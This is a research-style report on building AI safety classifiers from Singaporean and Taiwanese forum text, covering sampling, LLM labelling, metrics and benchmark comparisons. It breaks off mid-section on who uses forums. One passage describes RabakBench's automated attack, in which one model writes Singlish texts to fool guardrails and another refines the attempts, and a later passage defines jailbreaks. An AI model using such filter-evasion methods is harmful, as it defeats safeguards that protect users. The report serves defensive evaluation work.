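# Building AI safety datasets from community forums: representativeness, consent and alternatives

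## What is a forum-derived safety dataset, and how is one made?

A safety dataset is a collection of texts, usually labelled as harmful or harmless, that developers use to train or test AI systems and the filters around them. Many of those filters are guardrails, which are classifiers that screen what users send to an AI system or what the system replies. A forum-derived safety dataset takes its texts from online discussion boards. Developers get the texts by scraping (automatically copying web content) or by downloading an archive that someone else has scraped.

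Developers go to forums mainly for examples of local harm, which is harmful content whose meaning or force depends on a particular place, language variety or community. For example, many people in Singapore write in Singlish, an English creole that mixes in Chinese, Malay, Tamil and dialects such as Hokkien. One Singlish slur is "ceca", from the Comprehensive Economic Cooperation Agreement, a trade pact between Singapore and India. Foo and Khoo (2024) explain in *LionGuard* that people use the word as an insult for Indian nationals. A filter trained mostly on American English may not flag it.

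Jessica Foo and Shaun Khoo built LionGuard, a guardrail, at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Their paper gives numbers for nearly every step of the process, including the awkward ones, so LionGuard is a good case to follow from start to finish.

It is not a typical case, though. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages and found that 70 used Twitter. Fifteen used Facebook, 13 the comment sections of news sites, 11 YouTube and 10 Reddit, and very few used traditional forums. Much of what researchers know about scraped text is therefore about Twitter, and general statements about forum data rest on fairly few cases.

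### The numbers used to judge a filter

The base rate is the share of texts in a population that are harmful. It is low on a general forum. Foo and Khoo looked through their Singaporean comments by hand and found only a small minority unsafe. A low base rate makes accuracy nearly useless as a score, because if 2 comments in 100 are harmful, a filter that never flags anything is right 98% of the time.

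Researchers report precision and recall instead. Suppose 100 comments include 10 harmful ones, and a filter flags 12 comments, 8 of them harmful. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 8/12 or 0.67. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, here 8/10 or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / 1.47 ≈ 0.73

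A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so excellent recall cannot make up for terrible precision.

Most classifiers give each text a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as harmful. F1 measures a filter at one cut-off, while average precision covers all of them. It is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off falls. If a classifier scores ten comments and the only two harmful ones get the highest and fourth-highest scores, precision is 1/1 at the first harmful comment and 2/4 at the second, and average precision is the mean of the two, 0.75.

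Random guessing earns an average precision of about the share of harmful examples in the test set, so a score means little without knowing that share. Foo and Khoo tried building their classifier on HateBERT, a language model that other researchers had retrained on offensive Reddit comments. This classifier scored 0.08 on data of which somewhere between 6% and 8% was unsafe, which is hardly better than random guessing.

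The last measure is how often annotators agree on the labels. An annotator is a person, or a language model used in a person's place, who labels texts. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 comments. Both mark 90 as harmless and 4 as harmful, and they split on the remaining 6, three each way. They agree on 94%, but when harmful comments are rare, much of the agreement can come from chance. Each annotator marks 7% of the comments as harmful, and two people labeling at random at that rate would agree about 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible, which gives (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54.

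### Which boards, and how researchers reach them

Forum texts come mostly from general local forums, Reddit communities and extremist boards. The choice of source determines much about the resulting dataset.

LionGuard's main local source was Eat-Drink-Man-Woman, a board on the Singaporean site HardwareZone. Foo and Khoo describe it as notorious for misogynistic and xenophobic comments, but its threads cover many subjects and most posts are harmless. Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators, so a researcher can select a country or topic by name. Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Gab, a lightly moderated network popular with the American far right, contain far more hate per page, so a researcher can find examples quickly. But that hate comes from one movement, and a filter trained on Stormfront would not learn to recognise Singaporean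 slurs such as "ceca".

Researchers often pick a board because they expect to find hate there. Wang and colleagues counted 26 datasets sampled from particular pages, accounts or subreddits for this reason. Choosing a board this way is already a mild form of enrichment, which means deliberately selecting threads or keywords likely to contain harm so that a sample has enough harmful examples.

The most direct way to collect a forum's text is crawling, in which a program visits each page and extracts the comments. This works on any public board, including small local ones that offer no other way to collect their comments. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025) reviews 140 publications and includes researchers who crawled comment sections on news sites and researchers who crawled blogs listed in directories of hate sites. Some resorted to taking screenshots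 by hand for Yik Yak, an app for anonymous local posts.

Many Reddit crawlers relied on being able to request a machine-readable version of a page without logging in. Reddit has now ended this logged-out access, while logged-in access continues, according to Tech for Dev (2026), which quotes the company's notice of 28 May 2026.

The official way to get forum data is through the platform's API (application programming interface), which lets programs request data under the platform's rules. Reddit's API was once open to almost anyone. In April 2023 the company announced that it would begin charging for access, though Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, promised that researchers would keep free access, according to Fortune (2023). By 2025 Reddit was granting access case by case, according to *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*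 (2025). NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, which assessed the API in Brazil, the European Union and the United Kingdom, also found that users must first get a developer or research account approved.

OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes plans for a dedicated programme for academics called Reddit for Research. However, the researcher Ari Stillman said at a conference in October 2025 that the promised programme had still not appeared, as Snurb (2025) noted in *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data*.

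Even approved access can yield incomplete data. *PETLP* (2025) describes a June 2023 test on 18 current-affairs subreddits in which the official interface returned few posts more than about six months old. The gaps can be larger on other platforms. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the research interfaces of very large platforms left out up to about half of the material visible to ordinary users and up to about 83% of the contextual metadata. The audit covered platforms that European law requires to open data to researchers. Reddit was not one of them in 2024, as House Science Committee Democrats (2024) noted in a letter to the company, so the percentages may not apply to it.

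A six-month window would have ruled out a dataset like LionGuard, whose comments span 2020 to 2023. For its Reddit half, GovTech used Pushshift, a third-party archive that had been copying Reddit since 2015. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes how scheduled programs fetched new posts and placed them in a queue for processing. The system then stored the posts in a searchable database and wrote them to monthly files. By April 2019, the archive held about 651 million submissions and 5.6 billion comments from nearly 2.9 million subreddits. Each record included the text, the author's account name, the subreddit, the time of posting and the time of retrieval.

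Researchers could download the monthly files or search the whole archive through Pushshift's interface, which returned up to five times as many items per query as Reddit's. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) notes that the archive may lack posts that moderators or users deleted before Pushshift collected them.

Reddit ended general access to Pushshift in 2023, but this seems to have changed who distributes copies of Reddit data more than whether people can get them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses six years of posts, up to December 2025, from Arctic Shift, a third-party system that mirrors Pushshift's data. Arctic Shift publishes new files every month, and *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) uses posts as recent as April 2026. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) uses Reddit files from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for researchers.

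### LionGuard: from 8.9 million comments to 138,000

Foo and Khoo collected the comments from all threads between 2020 and 2023 on Eat-Drink-Man-Woman and three subreddits: r/Singapore, r/SingaporeHappenings and r/SingaporeRaw. They ended up with about 8.9 million comments, which was far more than they could afford to label, and far too small a share of them were harmful.

They enriched the sample by taking whole threads that discussed a controversial topic or contained an offensive word, using a list of about ninety such topics and words. The list included slurs and vulgar abbreviations, but also plain words such as "indian", "filipino", "foreign" and "drug", the phrase "presidential election", and the names of people who had been in the news. This produced a pool of roughly 400,000 comments, from which they drew 69,000 at random. They drew another 69,000 at random from outside the pool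 to include ordinary topics and language.

Many datasets are made by taking only the comments that match a keyword (Wang and colleagues counted 73 that used keyword sampling). Taking whole threads can also capture nasty replies that contain none of the keywords, but most replies are harmless. Only 8,375 of the 138,000 texts, about 6%, were labelled "unsafe". Even if all of those came from the enriched half, about seven in eight comments in that half would not have the label.

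The two draws took equal numbers of comments from pools of different sizes, so a comment in the smaller pool was much more likely to enter the dataset.

| Pool | Comments available | Comments drawn | Chance of inclusion | Comments each drawn text stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads with a listed topic or offensive word | about 400,000 | 69,000 | 17.25% | about 6 |
| All other threads | about 8,500,000 | 69,000 | 0.81% | about 123 |

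A comment in the chosen threads was about 21 times as likely to be included as a comment elsewhere (69 of 400, compared with 69 of 8,500). Those threads make up 4.5% of the comments Foo and Khoo collected and 50% of the comments they labelled.

So the dataset does not represent the forums. For example, counting its comments about foreign workers would greatly overstate how much Singaporeans discuss foreign workers online. Likewise, the 6% figure is not the share of unsafe comments on HardwareZone and Reddit.

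The published totals put the unsafe share of the full 8.9 million comments anywhere between about 0.5% and 6%, assuming the chosen threads were at least as bad as the rest. Call the unsafe rate p in the chosen threads and q everywhere else. Half of the dataset comes from each group, so p and q must average about 6.1% and add up to about 12.1%. The chosen threads hold only 4.5% of all comments, so the overall rate is 0.045p + 0.955q. If all the unsafe comments were in the chosen threads (q = 0), that rate would be about 0.5%. If the word list had been useless and the two rates were equal, it would be about 6%.

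With a separate count of unsafe texts for each half, one could weight each text by the number of comments it stands for, 6 or 123, and estimate the rate directly. Foo and Khoo give only a single count for both halves. This hardly matters for building a filter, which was their purpose, but it does matter to anyone who reuses such a dataset for another purpose, such as surveying a forum. A column recording which pool each text came from would be easy to keep.

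Enrichment also affects how well a filter's test scores predict its performance elsewhere. If a filter catches 80% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, about 72% of its flags will be correct in a test set where 6% of texts are harmful. On a stream where 1% of texts are harmful, only 29% of its flags will be correct. LionGuard's test texts were a random 15% of the same enriched collection (Foo and Khoo kept each thread within one split so that the classifier was not tested on conversations it had trained on). Its test precision therefore applies to that mixture of texts, and chatbot users will send it a different mixture.

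Enrichment is still defensible, because if the true rate were near the bottom of the range, a purely random draw of 138,000 comments would have held only about 750 unsafe texts. Even after enrichment, the dataset had only 82 texts for self-harm, 101 for harassment, 147 for encouraging public harm and 153 for violence. About 87% of the unsafe texts carry the label "toxic", which covers anything rude, disrespectful or profane.

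The word list also limits what enrichment can do, because it mainly adds examples of harms the designers already know about. If Foo and Khoo did not think to list a kind of harm, and it turned up in threads with none of the listed words, it could enter the dataset only through the general draw, with a chance below 1%.

Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, describe a successor whose training data departs even further from the forum's own proportions. To improve recall, they randomly discarded most of the safe texts until 13% of the training set was unsafe. They also cut back the more common kinds of harm to give the rare ones more weight, and removed near-duplicates. Of the final 26,207 training texts, 20,333 are forum comments, and the rest come mainly from existing English datasets and from chatbot-style rewrites of forum comments. Each step has a practical reason, but the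 resulting training set only remotely reflects what people actually write on HardwareZone.

### How three language models labelled the comments

Before labelling anything, Foo and Khoo decided what counts as harm. They adapted the categories of three existing filters, made by OpenAI, Meta and Google's Jigsaw unit, to Singapore's codes of practice for the internet. The result was seven categories: hateful, harassment, encouraging public harm, encouraging self-harm, sexual, toxic and violent. A text can fall under several, and it counts as unsafe if it falls under any.

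Language models labelled the comments. Each model received a comment and a long prompt with three parts. The first was context: that the comment was in Singlish, that Singapore's racial and religious setting mattered, and what fifteen slang terms, including "ceca", meant. The second was a set of example Singlish comments with the categories they met. The third was an instruction to go through the seven categories in turn and answer yes or no for each, with a reason. The prompt also included an instruction to lean towards flagging, by labelling anything with a 50% chance of being toxic. Foo and Khoo tried leaving out each part in turn, and the full prompt worked best.

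To choose the models, the team picked 200 comments that it thought a labeller would easily get wrong and labelled them itself, 143 as unsafe and 57 as safe. It then tested four models from 2023 against these labels: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2.

Llama 2 labelled nearly every text unsafe. In one case, a commenter mentioned always packing po chai pills, a common stomach remedy, for trips, and Llama 2 misidentified them as a sexual enhancement drug. Its recall was a perfect 1 and its precision 0.73, giving an F1 score of 0.84. The score was that high almost entirely because 71.5% of the texts in the answer key were unsafe. If only 6% of comments were harmful, a labeller that flagged every one would have an F1 score of about 0.11. Foo and Khoo noticed the problem and dropped Llama 2. The other three models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (precision 0.83), Claude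 2 (0.97) and PaLM 2 (0.83), labelled all 138,000 texts.

To interpret Singlish, the models relied partly on their training and partly on the fifteen slang entries the GovTech team put in the prompt. The search list used to find threads was about six times as long and included nicknames for ethnic and national groups that the prompt doesn't explain. For those words, the labels depend on what each model happened to learn in training.

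### What happens to the texts on which the models disagree

Labels from three models can be combined by majority or by consensus. Foo and Khoo compared the two rules against their 200-text answer key and chose consensus because they considered label accuracy the priority for a new dataset. They trained the main classifier, which sorts texts into safe and unsafe, only on the 99,597 texts (72.2% of the total) that all three models labelled the same way, and excluded the other 38,403.

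The consensus rule scored higher on the answer key, partly because Foo and Khoo, in their comparisons, computed F1 only on texts where the models agreed. This left out the hard texts, which made a high score easier to get.

The discarded quarter is not a random quarter. LionGuard also has a separate classifier for each category, and for these Foo and Khoo kept every text on which the models agreed about that one category. For six of the seven, the models agreed on over 96% of texts. For "toxic" they agreed on 72.4%, almost exactly the figure for the overall verdict. So the texts that fell out are nearly all ones where the models differed over whether something was rude enough to count. (The 96% is less reassuring than it looks. When about one text in a thousand is violent, three models that answered "no" every time would agree on all of them.)

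Singlish has many such borderline texts. A sample comment in Foo and Khoo uses "knn", a vulgar abbreviation, while the commenter complains of a hurt heart, calls a price "ok" and talks of sharing with friends. The comment counts as toxic because the definition includes anything profane, but it is hard to see who would want such talk between friends blocked. "Sinkie" is a put-down for Singaporeans that Singaporeans mostly use about themselves. A complaint about the actual trade agreement with India may be policy criticism, hostility towards Indians, or both. Careful readers could disagree about such texts, and a deployed filter will have to classify them daily although it was trained on few of them.

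Most dataset makers deal with disagreement in other ways. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 48 of the 135 datasets used a simple majority, 27 brought in additional annotators and 8 held meetings to discuss the cases. Nine discarded the disputed texts, as LionGuard did. Wang and colleagues warn that discarding texts loses the difficult cases, which may best reflect how ambiguous real speech is, and can reinforce bias.

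Tan and colleagues found evidence for dropping disputed texts when they retested the question for LionGuard 2, using newer labelling models chosen for their agreement with six human annotators. Dropping these texts produced a better filter than either majority voting or keeping the texts and weighting them in training by how the vote split. That is a fair argument for dropping them when training a small classifier on limited data, where wrong labels do real damage. How widely the result applies depends on the test, since texts with clear answers can't show how a filter handles unclear ones. The first LionGuard beat three general-purpose filters on Singlish, but disputed texts seem to have been dropped from that comparison in the same way.

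Discarding disputed texts also raises the base rate of unsafe texts. The 8,375 unsafe texts are 6% of the whole dataset but 8.4% of the part used to train the main classifier, because none of the discarded texts could count as unsafe under the consensus rule, though some of them surely were.

Agreement between the models also doesn't protect against a mistake that all three make. They came from different companies, but all were general-purpose systems and all used the same fifteen-entry slang list. If a slur was missing from the list and the models didn't recognize it, all three would probably have labeled it "no", and it would have passed the consensus test and entered the training set as an example of harmless speech.

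## What do forum posts reveal about local harms?

Local vocabulary is the most obvious thing a filter can learn from forum posts. In a 2020 HardwareZone comment that Foo and Khoo reproduce, the writer approves of anyone who is a "sinkie" but warns that a "ceca" had better keep quiet or Singaporeans will hit them. The comment threatens Indians, but none of its English words are alarming. The warning to keep quiet is in Malay, the word for "hit" is in Hokkien, and "ceca" comes from the name of a trade agreement.

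Foo and Khoo also looked at a few comments that general-purpose filters had misjudged. LionGuard did better on local terms such as "ceca" and "AMDK", which sarcastically describes white people as superior. The general filters seemed to do better when the only offensive words were ordinary English, such as "scum".

*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a guardrail built for Taiwanese users at Chunghwa Telecom's research laboratories. People in Taiwan often mix Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien, and they may write a Hokkien word using Chinese characters that only sound like it. One test prompt uses a crude Hokkien word, written this way, to ask how to have sex with a girl. Llama Guard 3, a general guardrail from Meta, classified the prompt as safe.

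A local speaker could put words like these in a glossary without scraping anything, but turns of phrase are harder to list. Taiwanese internet users often write in a form called "問卦", a mock question that invites gossip. One example asks how many years it will take homosexuals to die out now that they can marry. It contains no slur or threat, and read literally, it is a question about the future. About 69% of the unsafe texts that Llama Guard 3 missed in Chu and colleagues' test were written in the 問卦 form.

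Local text also contains phrases that sound harmful but aren't. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Singlish speakers who talk about jumping down the "MRT track" (the metro line) to express frustration. Most guardrails treat the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm. In Taiwan, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 21 safe texts in its strict mode, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine.

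But forum posts don't determine what counts as harm, so developers have to decide that before they label any. Tan and colleagues' labelling instructions for LionGuard 2 classify abuse about someone's sexuality as an insult, not hate, because their list of protected traits comes from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines. Chu and colleagues, by contrast, treat the Taiwanese remark about homosexuals dying out as hatred of a protected group.

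### What filters gain from local training data

In 2024, LionGuard scored an average precision of 0.819 on Singlish comments that Foo and Khoo had kept out of training. OpenAI's Moderation API scored 0.675, Jigsaw's Perspective API 0.588 and Meta's first LlamaGuard 0.459. With the cut-off at 0.5, LionGuard flagged 81% of the unsafe comments and the Moderation API flagged 56%, but a larger share of LionGuard's flags were wrong (its precision was 0.63, against 0.74). Those figures give F1 scores of about 0.71 and 0.64, a fairly modest lead for LionGuard at that cut-off.

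LionGuard's score depended on its embedding model as well as on the forum comments. The embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a small classifier learns from labelled comments which numbers go with harm. Foo and Khoo trained the same kind of classifier on the same comments with different embedding models. BGE Large, a general-purpose model, gave the score of 0.819, while SingBERT, which another developer had already adapted to Singaporean and Malaysian English, gave 0.194. When they trained BGE Large further on 500,000 unlabelled forum comments, the score fell slightly, to 0.794. The best result came from combining labelled local examples with a strong general model, and extra training on raw Singlish did not improve it.

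Tan and colleagues tested the value of local data more directly when they built LionGuard 2 in 2025. They kept the design of the filter fixed and changed only the training texts:

| Training texts | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Singaporean comments alone | 0.803 |
| Public English datasets alone | 0.453 |
| Both | 0.815 |

Adding English data to the local comments raised the score by only 0.012, while adding local comments to the English data raised it by 0.362. Some English datasets lowered F1 by as much as 30%, and the team removed them.

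This is the best evidence in the Singaporean work that local text matters, but the English-only filter may have been a weak baseline. The English sets that Tan and colleagues kept consist of chatbot safety prompts, Reddit posts from communities such as r/SuicideWatch, and titles of pornographic videos. They dropped HateXplain, a collection of English comments labelled for hate and offence. If the English-only filter was trained on the sets they kept, its training data contained few ordinary insults or hateful comments in any dialect, and this accounts for some of the 0.35 gap between the first two rows.

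TWGuard shows a similar gain from a different starting point. Chu and colleagues further trained Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese text from two existing collections, one of about 25,000 real conversations with TWLLM, an experimental Taiwanese chatbot, and one of about 75,000 posts from the Gossiping board of PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board. They used only the users' messages from the conversations and the titles of the posts.

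On a test of 665 Taiwanese texts, the extra training that produced TWGuard raised Llama Guard 3's F1 from 0.676 to 0.965. Most of the gain came from catching harm the original model had missed. Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 unsafe texts, and TWGuard missed about 8. TWGuard also wrongly flagged fewer of the 532 safe texts, about 1 compared with 14 for Llama Guard 3 and 21 for Qwen3Guard in strict mode, the strongest competitor by F1.

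In a side experiment, Chu and colleagues trained a version of their classifier on just 1,078 texts, half of them unsafe and none machine-written, and it still reached an F1 score of 0.956. By comparison, Qwen3Guard's training data included roughly 107,000 Mandarin prompts.

### RabakBench: turning forum text into a test

RabakBench is a set of test cases for measuring how well guardrails handle Singaporean language. ("Rabak" is local slang for "extreme.") Chua and colleagues at GovTech and the Singapore University of Technology and Design built it in three stages.

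The RabakBench team first gathered Singlish texts from three sources. Some are comments from local web forums, and others are forum comments that the team turned into questions and instructions using templates. The rest come from an automated attack on five filters, including LionGuard and OpenAI's. One language model wrote a Singlish text meant to fool a filter, the filter classified it, and a second model suggested how to improve the next attempt. The team kept the attempts that succeeded, and a human reviewer removed those that made no sense or didn't fit local usage. No source supplied more than 41% of the 1,341 texts, so most of RabakBench doesn't consist of unaltered forum comments.

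In the second stage, three language models labelled every text, and a majority vote decided each label. Chua and colleagues had chosen these models from six candidates by comparing their labels with those of six people fluent in Singlish on 50 examples. The models' agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa. In the third stage, the team translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, which brought the total to 5,364.

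Thirteen guardrails took the test, and their average F1 scores across the four languages ranged from 0.215 to 0.823. These six show the spread:

| Guardrail | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 0.665 | 0.006 | 0.185 | 0.006 | 0.215 |
| Perspective API | 0.378 | 0.505 | 0.243 | 0.010 | 0.284 |
| WildGuard | 0.789 | 0.688 | 0.390 | 0.023 | 0.473 |
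| LlamaGuard 4 | 0.605 | 0.542 | 0.659 | 0.738 | 0.636 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.817 | 0.866 | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.823 |

Chua and colleagues report that WildGuard averaged 0.861 on standard English tests but only 0.473 on theirs, and they call such drops a "localization blind spot". WildGuard did fairly well on Singlish but very poorly on Malay and Tamil, which suggests that its drop comes mostly from trouble with those languages rather than with Singaporean slang. The Singlish scores are a better guide to local harm, and they show a real weakness in some filters and a mild one in others.

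The two best guardrails are general models not built for Singapore. Chua and colleagues gave RabakBench's own definitions of harm to gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a written policy as part of its input, and it had the best Singlish score of the thirteen guardrails. Some errors that look like ignorance of local language may therefore come from a mismatch in the definitions of harm, which a developer can fix by writing the definitions down.

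The scores also need careful interpretation because most of RabakBench's texts (76.6%) are unsafe, as in the answer key on which Llama 2 scored well by flagging nearly everything. A filter that flagged every text would have an F1 of about 0.87, higher than the average for any of the thirteen filters. The test is also harder for the filters targeted by the automated attack, because it includes texts selected for fooling them. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard were not targets.

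### Does the lead survive an independent test?

The first LionGuard had several advantages on its own test. Its training and test comments came from the same collection, and the same three language models labelled them. The labelling prompt explained the word "ceca", which Foo and Khoo also used to pick threads. A high score shows that LionGuard learned to reproduce these labels on this kind of text, but it is weaker evidence that LionGuard recognises harm in Singlish generally.

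The rival filters also applied different rules. Most of LionGuard's unsafe comments carry the broad "toxic" label, and Foo and Khoo's comparison of categories lists no equivalent in OpenAI's filter or LlamaGuard. When one of those filters let a friendly but vulgar comment through, it counted as a miss, though the filter may have interpreted the comment correctly.

Foo and Khoo checked the labels against human judgments by having 95 paid workers label 11,997 of the texts, with three workers per text. All three workers agreed on whether a text was safe in only 52.9% of cases. When the three workers agreed and the three models also agreed, the workers and models gave the same answer 94.1% of the time. This agreement is reassuring about clear cases, but it was measured on just 3,332 texts, or 28% of those the workers saw.

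The first LionGuard did poorly in later tests. Tan and colleagues compared version 1.1 with newer filters, and on the Singlish part of RabakBench it scored an F1 of 0.584, below OpenAI's 0.640. The comparison was partly unfair, because the RabakBench attack had targeted LionGuard among other filters, and OpenAI had upgraded its own filter in 2024. But LionGuard also did badly on a test without this bias.

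SGHateCheck (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) is a test suite built without forum posts. The team started from HateCheck, an English suite of short sentence templates with a gap for the name of a group, such as "[group] are a pest". Software produced first drafts in Singlish, Malay and Tamil, and bilingual translators corrected or rewrote them. Local experts helped choose the groups and slurs to fill the gaps. Native speakers then checked a large sample of the finished sentences, and the team discarded any whose intended label wasn't confirmed by a majority. The suite also includes harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as swearing at a noisy siren.

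On the Singlish sentences, version 1.1 of LionGuard scored 0.455 and OpenAI's filter scored 0.896. LionGuard, which was trained on forum comments, did poorly on plain, tidy hate speech that OpenAI's general filter mostly caught. One likely reason is that only 537 of the 138,000 texts in LionGuard's dataset are labelled "hateful".

LionGuard 2 fared much better. These are its F1 scores next to those of the best general filter that Tan and colleagues tried on each test:

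| Test | Who wrote the texts | Who labelled them | LionGuard 2 | Best general filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2's own test set | Forum users, plus a model's rewrites | Three language models | 0.770 | 0.571 (AWS) |
| RabakBench, Singlish | Forum users, plus rewrites and model-written attacks | The same three models | 0.881 | 0.696 (AWS) |
| SGHateCheck, Singlish | Template writers and translators | People | 0.988 | 0.896 (OpenAI) |
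| 391 handwritten cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil | Native speakers | Native speakers | 0.727 | 0.742 (Azure) |

LionGuard 2 leads by about 0.2 on the two tests labelled by the same three models that labelled its training data. Its lead falls to 0.09 on SGHateCheck and disappears on the handwritten cases because it scored only 0.411 in Tamil. On those cases it still led by 0.024 in Chinese and 0.083 in Malay, although its training data contained those languages only where Singlish speakers mixed them in. So local data still helps in independent tests, but by roughly half as much or less.

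Ng and colleagues acknowledge that SGHateCheck's fixed templates miss the mixing of languages common in Singapore, which is much of what makes Singlish hard for a filter. The models they trained on English, Mandarin and Malay hate speech did almost as badly on the original English HateCheck (an F1 of 0.535) as on the Singlish version (0.507). Ng and colleagues worked independently of the forum data, but one of them, Roy Ka-Wei Lee, also co-wrote the papers on LionGuard 2 and RabakBench.

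LionGuard 2 also scores a near-perfect 0.997 on SGToxicGuard, but this adds little evidence. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) built that test by extending SGHateCheck, so it contains variations on the same sentences.

This evidence includes no Taiwanese equivalent of SGHateCheck. Chu and colleagues took TWGuard's test texts from the same pool as its training texts, and say they lacked the data to test it on a separate Taiwanese dataset. Existing filters had also given the pool's safe texts low toxicity scores, so those texts are easier than average to classify. The pool's 1,302 unsafe texts consist of 621 PTT titles, 48 real chatbot prompts and 633 prompts that a language model wrote. If the team split the pool at random, only about five of the 133 unsafe test texts are prompts that a real person typed to a chatbot.

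### Do people talk to chatbots the way they post?

A chatbot guardrail screens questions and instructions, not forum threads. Chu and colleagues' two sources allow a rare side-by-side comparison of these kinds of text. They ran both collections through Perspective and OpenAI's filter to find texts worth a closer look, then had people label those.

| | PTT titles | Chatbot prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts before screening | about 76,000 | 21,012 |
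| Selected for human labelling | 2,009 | 930 |
| Received a clear label | 1,589 | 930 |
| Unsafe | 621 (39%) | 48 (5%) |

The screening picked out suspicious texts, so the 39% and 5% are not base rates. If every text it left out were safe, the base rates would be about 0.8% for PTT and 0.2% for the chatbot, but the true rates could be higher. Existing filters were evidently much worse at identifying unsafe chatbot prompts, since 95% of the prompts they helped select were safe. The annotators had more difficulty with the forum text. They excluded 420 PTT titles as uncertain or outside their criteria, but no chatbot prompts.

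Harm also takes a different form in forum posts than in chatbot prompts. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *ToxicChat* that people on social media usually state their views, while chatbot users ask for things. A hateful post is harmful because of what it says about someone, but a dangerous prompt can be polite, since the harm lies in the answer it asks for. Some users also write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules, often with a long, innocent-looking story. People have little reason to post these on a food and lifestyle board.

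This is why both GovTech projects rewrote forum comments as queries. Tan and colleagues wanted a wider range of styles in the training data, and Chua and colleagues wanted test cases in a form that chatbot guardrails are designed to handle. For LionGuard 2, GPT-4o mini was instructed to turn a comment into a natural question or command, keep the tone, topic and intent, use local terms, and preserve anything harmful. In an example from the instructions, a comment that calls someone's advice garbage becomes a question about how to scold a colleague for his "trash advice".

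The rewriting changes a comment's purpose as well as its grammar. The original comment is an insult, and the new text is a request for help with insulting somebody. In another example, a remark that a pretty woman is sexy becomes a question about where to find sexy women. The model keeps the slang but adds a wish that the commenter never expressed. Rewriting also can't supply the requests that people make only to chatbots, because the topics still come from the forum. Only 8% of LionGuard 2's training texts were rewrites of this kind.

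Lin and colleagues measured how badly training on other kinds of text can transfer to chat. They collected 10,166 prompts that people had typed to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Four researchers labelled the prompts with some help from existing filters, and 7.1% were toxic. The team then trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on the chatbot prompts:

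| Training data | F1 on chatbot prompts | Share of jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| HSTA, a hate speech dataset | 0.186 | 8% |
| Jigsaw's online comments | 0.284 | 5% |
| ConvAbuse, abuse aimed at earlier chatbots | 0.516 | 32% |
| Six older datasets combined | 0.427 | 5% |
| Vicuna prompts | 0.721 | 84% |

The version trained on ConvAbuse did better than the one trained on all six older datasets together, which suggests that the form of the text matters more than the amount. The last row has the same advantage as LionGuard's original result, because its training and test prompts came from the same chatbot and the same annotators. That may exaggerate the gap, but a filter that catches 5% of jailbreaks is still not much use.

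*Opir* (2026), a paper on a newer safety classifier, still cites ToxicChat as evidence that toxicity on forums differs greatly from the role-play and instructions that chatbot users write.

A comparison of the two LionGuard models suggests the same thing. The first, trained only on forum comments, scored 0.316 on SORRY-Bench and 0.347 on SimpleSafetyTests, two English tests made up entirely of unsafe chatbot prompts. LionGuard 2 scored 0.737 and 1.000. About 18% of its training texts were rewritten comments or came from a dataset of English chatbot prompts and replies. Tan and colleagues also changed the embedding model and the harm categories, so the improvement can't be attributed to the chat-style texts alone.

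TWGuard's result is more encouraging. It scored 0.645 on ToxicChat's English prompts, up from 0.538 for Llama Guard 3, so training on Taiwanese text didn't hurt its performance on chat and may have helped. But TWGuard learned from thousands of real chatbot prompts as well as PTT titles, and it started from a model that Meta had already trained to screen conversations. Its score therefore doesn't show what forum posts alone would have achieved.

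Singapore lacks a labelled sample of what people there type to chatbots. The Singaporean tests use forum comments, rewrites, templates, model-written attacks and cases that native speakers made up. GovTech could probably collect such a sample, because LionGuard 2 already screens text for applications across the Singapore government.

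## Whose speech and whose harms are missing?

Mistakes by a government-wide filter such as LionGuard 2 can affect almost anyone who lives in Singapore, but a much narrower group of people wrote its local training text. Residents, people who use a forum, people who post on it and people whom the posts attack are distinct populations that overlap less than one might expect. For example, a domestic worker from the Philippines can be a regular target on a board she has never opened.

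Sunlight AfA's *Detailed Sensing Poll Findings and Research Roadmap* presents a January 2022 survey of 1,049 people, matched to Singapore's resident population by sex, age and race. The sample was 51% female, 75% Chinese, 13% Malay and 12% Indian or other, and 36% were 55 or older. The survey covered only citizens and permanent residents, so it left out migrant workers on temporary permits.

### Who uses the forums, and who writes the posts

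Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 American adults in the first half of 2026, and 25% said they ever use Reddit. The share varied a lot between groups:

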